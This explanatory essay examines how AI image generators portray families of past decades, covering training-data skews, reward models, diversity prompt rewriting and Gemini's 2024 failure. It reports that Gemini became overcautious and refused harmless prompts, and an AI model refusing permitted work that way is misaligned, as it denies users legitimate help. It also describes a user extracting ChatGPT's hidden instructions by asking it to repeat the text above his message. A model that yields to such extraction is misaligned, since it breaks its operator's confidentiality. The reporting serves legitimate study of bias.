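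Roland Meyer, who noticed the pull towards 1950s suburbia, writes in *Platform Realism. AI Image Synthesis and the Rise of Generic Visual Content* that the look a generator gives a decade such as the 1940s may combine documentary photographs from that decade with staged magazine illustrations, Hollywood films of the 1980s and video games. The result is a plausible style that belongs to no particular year, which he calls "pastness", a word borrowed from the literary theorist Fredric Jameson.

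If Meyer is right, his observation about suburbia is compatible with Lewandowski's about the 2010s. A generator's picture of a 1950s family could reflect how a recent advertisement portrays the 1950s, just as its Alice of 1860 resembled a film from 2010. This remains a hypothesis, because neither Meyer nor Lewandowski traced a generated picture back to the model's training data.

Meyer also tried the prompt "family" in Midjourney, a commercial generator. In March 2023 its images showed more ethnic diversity than those from earlier versions, but by June white families were the norm again. He infers that customers disliked the change, though he has no direct evidence of the company's reasons. When ChatGPT rewrote the same prompt, it could add both diversity and a setting, such as a picnic. A picnic implies leisure, so prompt rewriting can also affect a family's apparent class.

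*False Heroes and a Disappearing Soldier*, Nickl's 2025 profile of Meyer, reports that Germany's far-right AfD party uses AI-generated, nostalgic images of mostly rural families in its propaganda. Meyer thinks image generators suit this purpose because they combine old clichés into a past that never existed.

The essay *Vantablack. Generative AI as premonition* (2025) goes further and rejects accuracy as a standard for generated pictures. It argues that an image of an old white pope is no more historically accurate than one of a female pope, since neither shows a real person, and that people can only judge whether they want such images. This is a fair point about an invented pope, but it doesn't apply to re-creations. The Warsaw photograph contains children, so a picture meant to reproduce it is wrong if it leaves them out, regardless of what viewers want.

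### Newer models and old family albums

In the introduction to *A Generated Family of Man*, the foundation's director, George Oates, wonders what would happen if someone reran the experiment later. Nobody seems to have done so with a model from 2025 or 2026. Distorted hands and faces would probably be rarer now than in 2023, but it's unclear whether the prompt for the Austrian family would still need the words "working class".

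Recent tests have mostly given the model the photograph itself. *Gemini copies images almost perfectly* compared how exactly several models could re-create a supplied picture, and Gemini 3 Pro Image did best. In *Converting black and white photos to color with GPT Image 2.5*, from September 2026, a blogger colorized his parents' wedding photographs. GPT Image 2.5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, while the older GPT Image 2 had spoiled the faces. Because he knew his parents' faces, he could notice subtle errors that a stranger could not.

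Copying a photograph is much easier than generating one from a description, because the people, their clothes and their home are already in the picture. But the model can still fall back on its defaults where the original is damaged or lacks color. eWeek's *6 AI Photo Restoration Trends* reports that restoring old family albums is especially popular with people who research their family history. Its suggested prompt includes instructions to preserve each person's identity, but also to "recover natural skin tones" and "improve clothing details". A faded black-and-white print may not contain enough information to recover a skin tone, so the model fills one in. Improving the clothing might also remove signs that the wearer was poor, such as patches on a coat.

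A researcher could test whether AI restoration gives families lighter skin or better clothes by using the Farm Security Administration's photographs, many of which survive as good negatives. The researcher would fade and scratch digital copies, have a model restore them, and compare the results with the originals.

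## What the training pictures contain

An image generator learns what a family looks like from pairs of pictures and captions. If it draws a white, comfortable family for "the 1950s", the obvious explanation is that its training pictures show such families. Outsiders can't check this for most commercial systems, but the training data for some older models were public, and researchers have counted the people in them.

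### Where the pictures come from

The best-known public collection of training pictures, LAION-5B, consists of 5.86 billion links to pictures on web pages, each with its alt text, the short description that a website attaches to a picture. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, studied the subset of about 1.2 billion pictures that Stability AI drew on to train its earliest Stable Diffusion models. Twenty-five websites, mainly online shops, web hosts and stock-photo agencies such as Getty Images, supplied 36% of those pictures.

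Companies have since disclosed less about their training data. Stability AI describes the data for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large only as "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". Adobe says it trained its Firefly generator on its own stock pictures and on openly licensed and public-domain work. Licensing addresses copyright, but it doesn't make the pictures representative, because agencies stock the kinds of family pictures that advertisers want to buy.

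### Counting the people

The largest count is of LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used software to find every person in the dataset and trained classifiers to label those who appeared large enough to judge. Two smaller studies relied on crowd workers. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) sampled Google's Conceptual Captions, a web collection of 3.3 million pictures. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) labeled skin color in COCO, a collection with captions written by paid workers.

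| | LAION-400M | Conceptual Captions | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| People labeled | 199.9 million | 35,347 | 28,315 |
| Men | 42% | 63.6% | 47.4% |
| Women | 35% | 35.1% | 23.7% |
| Largest racial or skin-color group | White, about 28% | White, 62.5% | Lighter skin, 61.0% |
| Next largest | Black, about 7% | 10% or less | Darker skin, 8.1% |

The white share looks low in LAION-400M because the classifier marked more than half of the people as unclear. Among those it assigned to a group, between 56% and 80% must have been white. Two human annotators agreed with each other about race only slightly more than with the classifier (a kappa of 0.65 against 0.64), so a better classifier wouldn't make the figure much more certain.

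Even 80% is below the 89.5% of Americans whom the 1950 census classed as white. A generator that reproduced the mix in LAION-400M regardless of date or country would draw too few white families for the United States in the 1950s and far too many for the world. But HistVis showed that generators do respond to the date, so the relevant figure is the white share among pictures whose captions resemble "a family in the 1950s", which nobody appears to have measured.

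There also seems to be no count of family pictures from any period. Only 17% of the LAION-400M pictures with people show both a man and a woman, so at most 17% can show a mother and father together. Girrbach and colleagues also used a model to describe each of the 200 million people, and a researcher could search these descriptions for parents, children and grandparents.

In the descriptions, some topics occurred with each group more often than chance would predict. Poverty and hunger were among the top topics for Black women, management for white men, and pregnancy and flowers for white women. A generator could learn class associations from pictures like these. But some of the associations may come from the model that wrote the descriptions rather than from the pictures.

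In Conceptual Captions, Garcia and colleagues' workers also labeled 35.7% of people as happy and only 2.3% as sad, afraid or angry. The most common activity was "posing", at 28.6%. Generated pictures of families smiling around a dinner table, whatever decade they depict, may partly reflect this habit of posing and smiling for photographs.

### How the skew could reach a picture of the 1950s

Four explanations are common for how a skewed collection leads to a skewed picture of a past family. Researchers have measured parts of three of them:

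| Explanation | Measured | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|
| Few pictures are old | Dates in small research collections | Dates in any training set |
| Captions name race mainly when people aren't white | Captions in COCO; descriptions written by models | Captions of old family pictures |
| "1950s" captions describe advertisements and retro photo shoots | Nothing | All of it |
| Filters for visual appeal remove plain snapshots | Scores of artworks and museum photographs | Scores of family snapshots |

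People took far fewer pictures before digital cameras. Two research collections fit this pattern, though neither is a training set for image generators. *From Culture to Clothing* (2021) used vintage photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and had more from later decades than from earlier ones. *IMAGO* (2020) is a collection of family-album photographs, 16,642 of which students labeled by year and subject. It has very few from before 1930.

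A shortage of old pictures could explain anachronisms, because a model with few examples of 1935 would have to rely on recent ones. It doesn't explain why the generators in HistVis drew more white people for earlier periods than for the 21st century, since relying on recent pictures should make families of the past look more like those of today.

**Captions name race unevenly.** The COCO workers mentioned race for 0.54% of the people who appeared Black and 0.03% of those who appeared white. About a quarter of the captions that called someone white also described a person of another race. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports a similar pattern in English, Dutch and German.

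How often captions name race matters because a prompt that doesn't mention race most resembles captions that don't either. Suppose 90 of 100 pictures of 1950s families show white families and 10 show Black ones. If captions named race as rarely as in COCO, removing those that did would leave a white share that still rounds to 90.0%, because even an 18-fold difference in how often captions name race has almost no effect when so few name it at all.

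Alt text on the web may be different, since stock agencies want customers to find "African American family" in a search. Suppose captions named race for 30% of the white families and 68% of the Black ones. Among the captions without a race word, the white share would be

$$\frac{90 \times 0.70}{90 \times 0.70 + 10 \times 0.32} = \frac{63}{66.2} \approx 95\%.$$

In LAION, 30% of captions for male mechanics give the person's gender, compared with 68% for female mechanics. No one has published equivalent rates for the race of families. Taylor and colleagues did search captions for racial terms, and found "white" or "whites" in the captions of 9,617 of the roughly 625,000 pictures with the highest scores for visual appeal. Presumably many of these captions describe white dresses or white walls.

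Newer generators learn partly from captions written by other models, but this probably hasn't removed the problem. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared what such models wrote about similar pictures of Black and white people. The models often described Black people as "Black" or "African-American" but didn't describe white people as "white" or "Caucasian". In one model's invented life stories, a Black male runner grew up in a "low-income neighborhood" and a white female runner had successful businesspeople as parents. Captions are normally plain descriptions without life stories, but a word such as "urban" could carry the same association into the training data.

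CLIP, which early Stable Diffusion models use to process the prompt, has learned the same convention. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) tested whether CLIP matched each face better to "a photo of a person" or to a caption that also named the person's race. In three collections of faces, CLIP matched white faces better to the neutral caption 51%, 54% and 33% of the time. In two of the three, it did so much less often for the other groups.

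A family snapshot from 1955 is likely to have a caption such as "Grandma with the kids", if it has one at all. People who sell vintage advertisements, diner furniture or petticoat dresses have a reason to write "1950s". If advertisements and retro photo shoots dominate the pictures labeled with the decade, that would explain the suburban look that Meyer noticed, but this is a guess.

The pictures that De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić generated are weak evidence against the idea that color advertisements and modern photo shoots dominate the training pictures of the 1950s. If they did, the generators should have drawn the decade mostly in color, but at least half of each model's pictures were monochrome. Someone could settle the question by searching LAION's captions for "1950s" and "family" and sorting a few hundred of the matching pictures into snapshots, press photographs, advertisements and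 recent imitations.

**Filters for visual appeal.** LAION's aesthetic filter is a small network that predicts how much people would like a picture, from 1 to 10. Schuhmann built it by himself and based some design choices on his own taste. About 60% of the pictures it learned from came from an online photography competition between 2002 and 2012. Most of the rest were AI-generated pictures rated by people interested in AI. Nobody trained the filter to recognize a valuable family snapshot, so it might reject a blurred picture of children on a porch.

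Taylor and colleagues ran the filter on the Metropolitan Museum of Art's online collection. Of 6,685 pictures from the photographs department, only 15 (0.22%) scored 6.5 or more, the usual threshold for "high quality". An even smaller share of web pictures passes that threshold, about 625,000 (0.03%) of the 2.3 billion with English captions in LAION-5B. At the looser threshold of 4.5, roughly half of the web pictures and more than half of the museum's photographs pass.

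So the filter doesn't reject photographs just because they are old. But museum photographs are much better composed than the average snapshot, and nobody has published scores for family albums. The filter is public, so it would be easy to score the IMAGO photographs.

The filter could also affect which moods and family structures appear in the training pictures. Pictures entered in competitions on themes such as fear tended to get lower ratings, so the filter may have learned to score somber scenes lower. Captions that mention LGBTQ+ people appeared in the top group less often than chance would predict. Of the 625,000 pictures in that group, only 102 had captions containing "gay" or "gays", and 20 had captions containing "lesbian" or "lesbians". A caption for a picture of two mothers doesn't need to include these words, but the counts are still very small.

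Filters with other purposes can have similar side effects. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) notes that OpenAI increased bias when it removed explicit pictures from DALL·E 2's training data, and then had to correct for it.

### Does generation exaggerate the skew?

Suppose that 92% of the training pictures matching a prompt show white families. The odds are 92 to 8, or 11.5 to 1. If generation squared those odds, the white share of the output would be

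$$\frac{11.5^2}{11.5^2 + 1} \approx 99.2\%.$$

Families of other races would fall from 80 in every 1,000 pictures to fewer than 8, so a user could easily conclude that the training pictures included none.

Guidance, the step that strengthens a prompt's effect, could do this. In an idealized model, if $O_c$ is the odds of a white family given the prompt, $O_0$ the odds without any prompt, and $w$ the guidance weight, the odds in the output are

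$$O_{\text{out}} = \frac{O_c^{\,w}}{O_0^{\,w-1}}.$$

With $w = 2$ and even odds without the prompt, this squares the odds. If the model already drew white people 80% of the time without a prompt ($O_0 = 4$), the output odds would be only 33 to 1, or 97%, because guidance exaggerates the prompt's effect, not the model's existing tendency. The formula is a rough guide. At 7.5, a usual weight for early Stable Diffusion models, it gives odds of over 10,000 to 1, but audits have found far more varied families than that.

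The best evidence on whether generators amplify bias concerns gender and jobs. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of people in 62 occupations with the training pictures for the same occupations. If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ the percentage in the training pictures, amplification is

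$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|.$$

In one example, women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but 10% in the generated ones, so the odds of an engineer being a man rose from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1, which happens to be exactly the square. However, many training captions mention gender, particularly when it is unexpected, and the test prompts never do. Among training pictures whose captions didn't mention gender, women were also about 10% of the engineers. The generator had roughly reproduced the gender ratio in the pictures whose captions most resembled the prompts.

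Over all the occupations, amplification shrank as the comparison became fairer:

| Basis of comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.6 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.7 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.8 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt, without gender words | 4.4 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.7 |

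Mismatched captions therefore explain about two thirds of the apparent amplification, and nearly all of it disappears when the prompts and captions are identical. The remaining amplification depended on the prompt's wording. In the fairest comparison that kept the original prompts, it was 1.1 points for "A photo of the face of" someone in an occupation and 8.7 points for "A portrait photo of" them. The analysis leaves out occupations where the training and generated pictures leaned towards opposite genders, and it can't separate out any bias from CLIP.

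If race works the same way, a generator might draw 95% white families from a collection that is 90% white without amplifying anything, because white families could make up 95% of the pictures whose captions don't mention race. In that case, better captions might help more than a different guidance setting. Users will see the same results whether or not the generator is amplifying the imbalance, because they will go on writing prompts that leave race out.

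Girrbach and colleagues studied the question using many more categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each category, they compared the share of women in the LAION-400M pictures with the share in about 100 pictures from Stable Diffusion. A straight line through the results explained about 64% of the variation between categories. This is strong evidence that training pictures influence the output, but it isn't evidence against amplification, because the points could lie close to a line even if the generator exaggerated every imbalance.

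The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the categories appeared often enough with people who weren't white. The claim that generators amplify racial skew in pictures of families, past or present, is therefore still a conjecture.

### Tuning on human preferences

After the main training, developers often tune a generator to make pictures that people prefer. They ask people to pick their favorite of several pictures made from the same prompt, and train a scoring network, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the generator to produce pictures that score higher.

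This can narrow the range of people in the pictures even if raters have only a slight preference. In the standard mathematical treatment, tuning changes the probability of a picture $x$ from $p(x)$ to

$$p^*(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $r(x)$ is its score and $\beta$ controls how far the generator may move from its original behavior. Suppose 80% of a generator's families are white and their pictures score higher than the others by just $\beta$. Tuning multiplies the odds by $e \approx 2.7$, and the white share rises to 92%. Tuning with a $\beta$ half as large would raise it to 97%.

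In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether popular reward models have such preferences. They chose starting noise that made a generator draw, for example, an Asian woman for "A photo of a doctor". They then kept the prompt the same and adjusted the noise step by step to raise the reward model's score. With HPS, 89.2% of the pictures of people who weren't white turned into pictures of white people. With ImageReward, 76.1% did. People who were white at the start nearly always stayed white.

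The reward models must have contributed to the change, because people who weren't white mostly stayed that way when Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered the scores instead. If unusual starting pictures were only drifting back to the generator's default, they would have done so whatever the adjustment. The experiment didn't measure tuning, though, because it changed the noise for one picture at a time and left the generator itself unchanged. The prompts also didn't ask for families.

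Another of their results resembles the "loving" and "divorced" families that Stable Diffusion drew. VQAScore, which rates how well a picture fits its description, ranked pictures of white people highest for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones. A developer who used the score for tuning could strengthen that pattern without noticing.

The preference doesn't seem to be for light skin itself. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened only the skin in 210 real photographs. Two of the four scoring models, including LAION's aesthetic filter, tended to score the original above either altered version. On generated faces, however, the filter and HPS scored darker skin higher. Xu points out that this neither confirms nor refutes the results of Abdel Magid and colleagues, because race also involves hair and facial features.

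Xu's results for real faces apply to the filters that score photographs before training. The results for generated faces apply to the reward models that score generated pictures during tuning. Those results showed a preference for darker skin, which is a reason not to assume that every scoring model pushes image generators towards white families.

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tuned a generator that makes videos rather than still pictures. They tracked bias through each stage for 42 activities, including baking cookies in a cozy kitchen. Two widely used collections of human choices favored white people, the reward models trained on them favored white people more strongly, and the imbalance carried over into the tuned generator's videos. Tuning also made a person's apparent race and gender more consistent from frame to frame, which improves a video but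 also makes a stereotype more stable.

Cai and colleagues then changed the mix of people in the preference data. They report that reward models trained on deliberately counterbalanced choices can shift who appears in the videos. A developer can therefore use the same tuning step to narrow or widen the range of people shown.

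## Instructions to diversify, and what they did to pictures of the past

Retraining an image generator on a more balanced set of pictures is slow and expensive, so developers have mostly tried other ways to vary the people it shows. In July 2022, OpenAI introduced a technique in DALL·E 2 intended to make the people in its images reflect the diversity of the world's population. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says the technique took effect whenever a prompt mentioned a person, such as "firefighter", without giving a race or gender.

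In OpenAI's internal tests, users were 12 times as likely after the change to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. This doesn't show whether the mix matched the world's population. The world of 2022 would also be the wrong baseline for a prompt that names a country and a decade.

### How DALL·E 3 rewrote prompts

OpenAI released DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT in October 2023 and used GPT-4, the language model that rewrote users' prompts, to vary the people in its pictures. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the people in early users' pictures were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI therefore tuned GPT-4's instructions so that the model would describe more varied people when a prompt was "ungrounded", meaning that it didn't specify these traits.

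OpenAI scored several versions of this step against its own idea of ideal behavior. The untuned instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. Having a language model rewrite the prompt a second time raised the score to 75.3 or 77.1, depending on the model, but OpenAI left this second pass out of the launch version to keep the system fast and simple. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other, but the launch version scored much closer to the untuned system than to the best version OpenAI tested.

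Some of the side effects OpenAI found would matter for a picture of a family. Adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man in "mid-century attire" changed the scene behind him as well as his face. If a rewriting step adds a race to "a family in the 1950s", the house and street might change too. Another prompt specified the race of a guitarist but not of the woman playing the violin beside him. When he was Asian, she tended to look Asian too, but the same didn't happen when he was African, so specifying only that a father is Black might not change the mother's race. OpenAI illustrated each effect with only a few pictures, so it's hard to know how common the effects were.

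OpenAI didn't publish the wording of its instructions, but users got ChatGPT to reveal it. *How ChatGPT has Been Prompted to Respect Safety, Fairness, and Copyright* (Conitzer and Leben, 2024) includes a version that Leben obtained in December 2023 by asking the chatbot to repeat everything above his message. The instructions required GPT-4 to state a descent and a gender for each person, and to use all descents with "EQUAL probability". The descents listed as examples were Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White.

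A chatbot can make up text like this, but a complaint from the following month suggests that the rule was real. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a developer who asked DALL·E 3 for a child named Kate cooking with friends. The rewritten prompt made the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern. These are the same groups as in Leben's list, if "Caucasian" and "White" count as one.

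Because white people appear in the list twice, they would get a third of the probability if GPT-4 followed it literally. Suppose it then chose each parent in a family separately. The chance that both belonged to the same group would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 + 4\left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2 = \tfrac{2}{9} \approx 22\%,$$

so 78% of the couples would be interracial. In the 1960 census, about 0.4% of American married couples were. GPT-4 probably didn't follow the rule so literally, because the same instructions asked for choices "grounded in reality", and language models are bad at choosing at random. But the rule applied to each person, and the published part contains no exception for relatives or for the past.

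Conitzer found in January 2024 that OpenAI had removed the rule from ChatGPT's instructions, with obvious effects on pictures of scientists and basketball players. He and Leben don't know why the company removed it. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's current developer interface still revises image prompts automatically, but it also returns the revised text. A researcher could therefore submit the prompt "a family in the 1950s" a few hundred times and count how often the revision adds a race, a grandmother or a picnic, without having to interpret faces in the images.

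### Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people at the start of February 2024, using the Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era. According to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*, the tool also often did not produce pictures of white people when users asked for them, and conservative commentators accused Google of anti-white bias.

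Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. On February 23, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave two causes for the problem in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). First, Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Second, the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts as if they were sensitive.

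The tuning explains the images of the Founding Fathers, and the excess caution may explain the refusals to draw white people. A company could fix either fault without fixing the other. Raghavan doesn't say whether Google had changed the model or only the instructions it received, so outsiders can't tell how similar the Gemini failure was to the side effects of prompt rewriting in DALL·E 3.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told employees that the results were "completely unacceptable" and hoped to relaunch the feature within weeks, but it took six months. On August 28, 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced a newer model, Imagen 3, and paid subscribers were the first to get pictures of people again. SiliconANGLE (2024) quotes a Google manager, Dave Citron, as ruling out "depictions of minors". Under that policy, the relaunched tool couldn't draw a family with young children from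 any decade. 9to5Google reported that Google began letting free users generate pictures of people in early 2025.

An instruction to diversify the people in images suits a prompt for a dog walker but went badly wrong for the Founding Fathers. Neither prompt contains a racial term, so a rule that only checks whether the user has named a race would treat them alike. Anyone might walk a dog, so nearly any person in the picture would be correct, but the Founding Fathers were particular men whose race is a matter of record. To tell the two prompts apart, the system has to account for what the words imply as well as what they state.

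Many prompts that specify a period make one race likely without ruling out others. The German army of 1943 was overwhelmingly white, but it also had an Indian legion of a few thousand men, so a dark-skinned soldier in a German uniform is possible, though badly wrong as a default. Raghavan wrote that Gemini should respond accurately to prompts about "particular cultural or historical contexts", just as it should when a user asks for a white veterinarian. But that user has specified a race, and a historical context often doesn't.

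### The DoFaiR experiment

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much a diversity instruction reduces accuracy when a prompt concerns a historical event. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, lists groups of people who took part in such events and each group's real demographic makeup.

To collect the groups, the researchers asked GPT-4o to name ten famous events for each combination of period, culture and majority race or gender, and three groups of participants in each event. They then searched Wikipedia for passages about who the participants were. GPT-4o used these passages to label each group with its most common race or gender and to list all the races or genders present. After cleaning, the benchmark had 600 groups for race and 156 for gender. Two annotators checked 130 of them and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

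Wan and colleagues asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for a picture of the faces of representative members of each group. They repeated the request with two diversity instructions from earlier research. One asked for people "from diverse gender / racial groups", and the other said that anyone could belong to the group regardless of gender, skin color or race. They labeled the faces in the results with FairFace, the classifier also used for HistVis.

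One of their measures is accuracy about who is present. With FairFace's seven racial categories, it is the share of categories that the picture gets right, whether by including or by omitting them. Another compares the number of categories shown with the true number:

$$\text{divergence} = \text{average of } \frac{n_{\text{shown}} - n_{\text{true}}}{k},$$

where $k$ is the number of possible categories. Suppose a group was entirely white and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people. The picture is right about five of the seven categories, so its accuracy is 71%, and its divergence is $(3-1)/7$, or 29%.

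The table gives the results for DALL·E 3, averaged over the two diversity instructions. The last three rows are attempts to repair the damage.

| | Race: accuracy | Race: divergence | Gender: accuracy | Gender: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 19.0% | 78.4% | 5.2% |
| Diversity instruction | 56.5% | 29.7% | 70.7% | 21.2% |
| Same, with step-by-step reasoning | 63.9% | 22.3% | 70.9% | 22.5% |
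| Same, with facts from a language model | 63.5% | 24.1% | 79.2% | 7.1% |
| Same, with facts from Wikipedia | 69.0% | 14.7% | 78.4% | 4.7% |

Wan and colleagues summarize the damage as a 181.66% rise in divergence and an 11.03% fall in accuracy. The first figure is the average of four relative increases, two for race (50% and 63%) and two for gender (309% and 305%). It makes the change look larger than it was, because the gender increases are so large mainly due to a starting value of only 5.2%. In absolute terms, the average picture gained about three quarters of an extra racial category, and the change for gender is equivalent to about a third of the pictures gaining a second gender. The fall in accuracy is also relative, and corresponds to roughly 8 percentage points. One row of DALL·E 3's gender results is identical to a row for Stable Diffusion, which may be a copying error, so the figures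 for race are safer to rely on.

Stable Diffusion lost less accuracy, between 3 and 5 points on race and about 1 point or less on gender. In DALL·E 3, the instruction made pictures more racially diverse for 54.7% of the groups. Accuracy by this measure fell in 63.8% of those cases and did not fall in the rest.

Even without a diversity instruction, DALL·E 3's pictures showed an average of 1.3 more racial categories than the real groups had. OpenAI's prompt rewriting may have caused part of this excess, because Wan and colleagues used the developer interface with its default settings, and the complaint about Kate came from that interface. Errors by FairFace could also have contributed. If it misclassifies one man in a crowd of twenty white men as Latino, the picture counts as having two racial groups.

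Divergence is also a poor measure by itself, because it ignores which groups appear. A picture of the Founding Fathers as Black men would get a perfect divergence score of zero, since the men in the picture are all of one race and so were the real men, but it would score poorly on accuracy.

Wan and colleagues first had a language model reason step by step before writing the prompt. This helped with race but not with gender. In some cases, the model correctly identified that only men had taken part in an event, then produced a plan to change this because the instruction called for diversity.

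Adding facts to the prompt worked better. In one version, a language model supplied facts about the participants' race or gender from its training. In the other, the system retrieved Wikipedia passages, and a language model turned them into instructions about whom to show. The Wikipedia version raised racial accuracy by 22% in relative terms compared with the diversity instruction alone, making it slightly higher than with no diversity instruction. For gender, it only restored accuracy to its level without the diversity instruction.

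These scores are probably too favorable. The Wikipedia version used the same source and search procedure that Wan and colleagues used to label the correct answers. If Wikipedia is wrong or vague about a group, the remedy and the labels will tend to share the mistake. A better test would take the correct answers from historians. Wan and colleagues also tested the remedy only with DALL·E 3, because Stable Diffusion couldn't handle such long prompts and Google had switched off Gemini's pictures of people.

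ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its successors can do some of this without a researcher's help because they have a mode that searches the web before drawing. Searching should work well for groups like the Founding Fathers, where most sources agree, but it will be less help with a 1950s family. Even if the system finds the right census table, it still has to turn a figure such as "89.5% white" into a single picture.

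### One right answer or a distribution

DoFaiR's scoring would be badly misleading for families. Suppose a researcher added "American families of the 1950s" to the benchmark and correctly listed white, Black, East Asian and Latino people as present. A picture of a white family would score 57% because it omits three of the listed groups, while a picture of one family with a white father, a Black mother, an East Asian son and a Latino grandmother would score 100%. The measure works for a crowd at a historical event, but a single family shouldn't be expected to include every group in the country.

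For families, a set of pictures has to be compared with the population. The total variation distance is the share of pictures that would have to change category for the set to match the population, which in the 1950 census was 89.5% white, 10.0% Black and 0.5% other. A policy of showing only white families gives a distance of about 0.1. A policy of dividing the pictures equally among five racial groups gives a distance of about 0.7, because only 20% of the families are white.

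The all-white set is much closer to the census, but it leaves out 15 million Black Americans, more than the population of most countries at the time. The evenly divided set includes everyone, but someone who knew the 1950s only from such pictures would think that white people were a minority and that segregation had affected most of the country's families. The distance from the census measures only how many pictures are wrong, so it can't be used to decide which mistake is worse.

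A diversity instruction could do better than either policy if ordinary software, not the language model, made the random choice. The software would draw a family from a table based on the census and pass its description to the rewriting step. About one time in ten, the family would be Black. If the user asks for ten pictures at once, as the Gemini app allows, the software could choose nine white families and one Black family, which would roughly match the census. Families who were neither white nor Black, the remaining 0.5%, would still appear in very few sets.

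The draw would have to select race, income, housing and family structure together. A system that picked them separately would make Black families as prosperous as white ones in a decade when more than half of Black Americans were poor. It would also show too few Black children living with relatives other than their parents. A row from the table might be "Black, two parents, three children, tenant farmers, Georgia", which is enough for a plausible picture and leaves the generator much less to fill in with its defaults.

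### The dispute over accuracy and inclusion

Almost everyone, including Raghavan and OpenAI, agrees that a generator should follow an explicit request, although systems still fail at it. Popular AI cites an Adobe Firefly user who complained in September 2025 of unwanted mixtures of people in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions. People disagree about what a generator should show when the user hasn't specified.

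Conitzer and Leben set out four policies, using pictures of doctors in the United States as their example. Black people are about 14% of the US population but 6% of its doctors. The last column applies the same policies to families of the 1950s.

| Policy | Black share of doctors shown | Black share of 1950s families shown |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for each of five racial groups | 20% | 20% |
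| Match the general population | 14% | About 10% |
| Match the group in the prompt | 6% | About 10% |
| No intervention | Perhaps below 6% | Unknown |

For doctors, the second and third policies differ because Black Americans are underrepresented in the profession. Conitzer and Leben describe the choice as one between the world as it ought to be and the world as it is. For families, the two policies give nearly the same result, since most people of every race lived in families. They differ again when the prompt includes a class marker, such as a suburban house. William Levitt, who built the best-known postwar suburbs, refused to sell houses to Black families. For the prompt "a family outside their new suburban house in 1955", matching the general population would produce one Black family in ten, while matching the people who actually lived in such houses would produce far fewer.

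People who put accuracy first can argue that a picture of the past is a factual claim, even when the user only wanted an illustration, and that a child may learn history from it. The usual reply is that generators are inaccurate even without a diversity instruction, because they reproduce the skews of online pictures, which nobody chose for their historical value. This reply is correct, but it supports correcting the pictures towards the historical statistics, not towards an even mixture.

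One argument for going beyond those figures is that doing so could compensate for past unfairness, a possibility that Conitzer and Leben mention. Families whom advertisers and photographers ignored in the 1950s would appear as often as others. This argument is stronger for pictures of the present. A picture of a doctor in 2026 can show a child what she might become, but a picture of a Black family on a lawn in Levittown in 1955 hides that the developer kept Black families out. If enough pictures look like this, the past seems fairer than it was, and the people who were excluded lose part of the record of what happened to them.

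Supporters of inclusion reasonably answer that historical accuracy can become an excuse for a different stereotype. Nearly 45% of Black Americans were above the poverty line in 1959, and many owned homes and cars. If a generator showed Black families only in sharecroppers' cabins because they were poor on average, it would misrepresent them at least as badly as pictures of integrated suburbs do. Matching the full distribution of families' circumstances avoids both errors, but only across many pictures.

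Conitzer and Leben consider another position, that developers shouldn't intervene at all because an uncorrected system at least leaves the faults of its training data in the open. But most users never see enough pictures to notice a skew. Conitzer and Leben prefer visible instructions because outsiders can then find the shortcomings. For example, anyone who reads the "EQUAL probability" rule in their article can see that it would fail for most countries and periods.

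Unlike an image generator alone, a chatbot can also express uncertainty in text. It could ask which country the user has in mind, or add a sentence under the picture explaining that about one American family in ten was Black.

### The executive order on "woke AI"

The Gemini failure became part of American government policy in 2025. On July 23, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Its first example is an AI model that drew Vikings, the Founding Fathers and the pope with the wrong race or sex. The order doesn't name the model, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* connects the passage to Google's Gemini and to Imagine, a similar tool from Meta.

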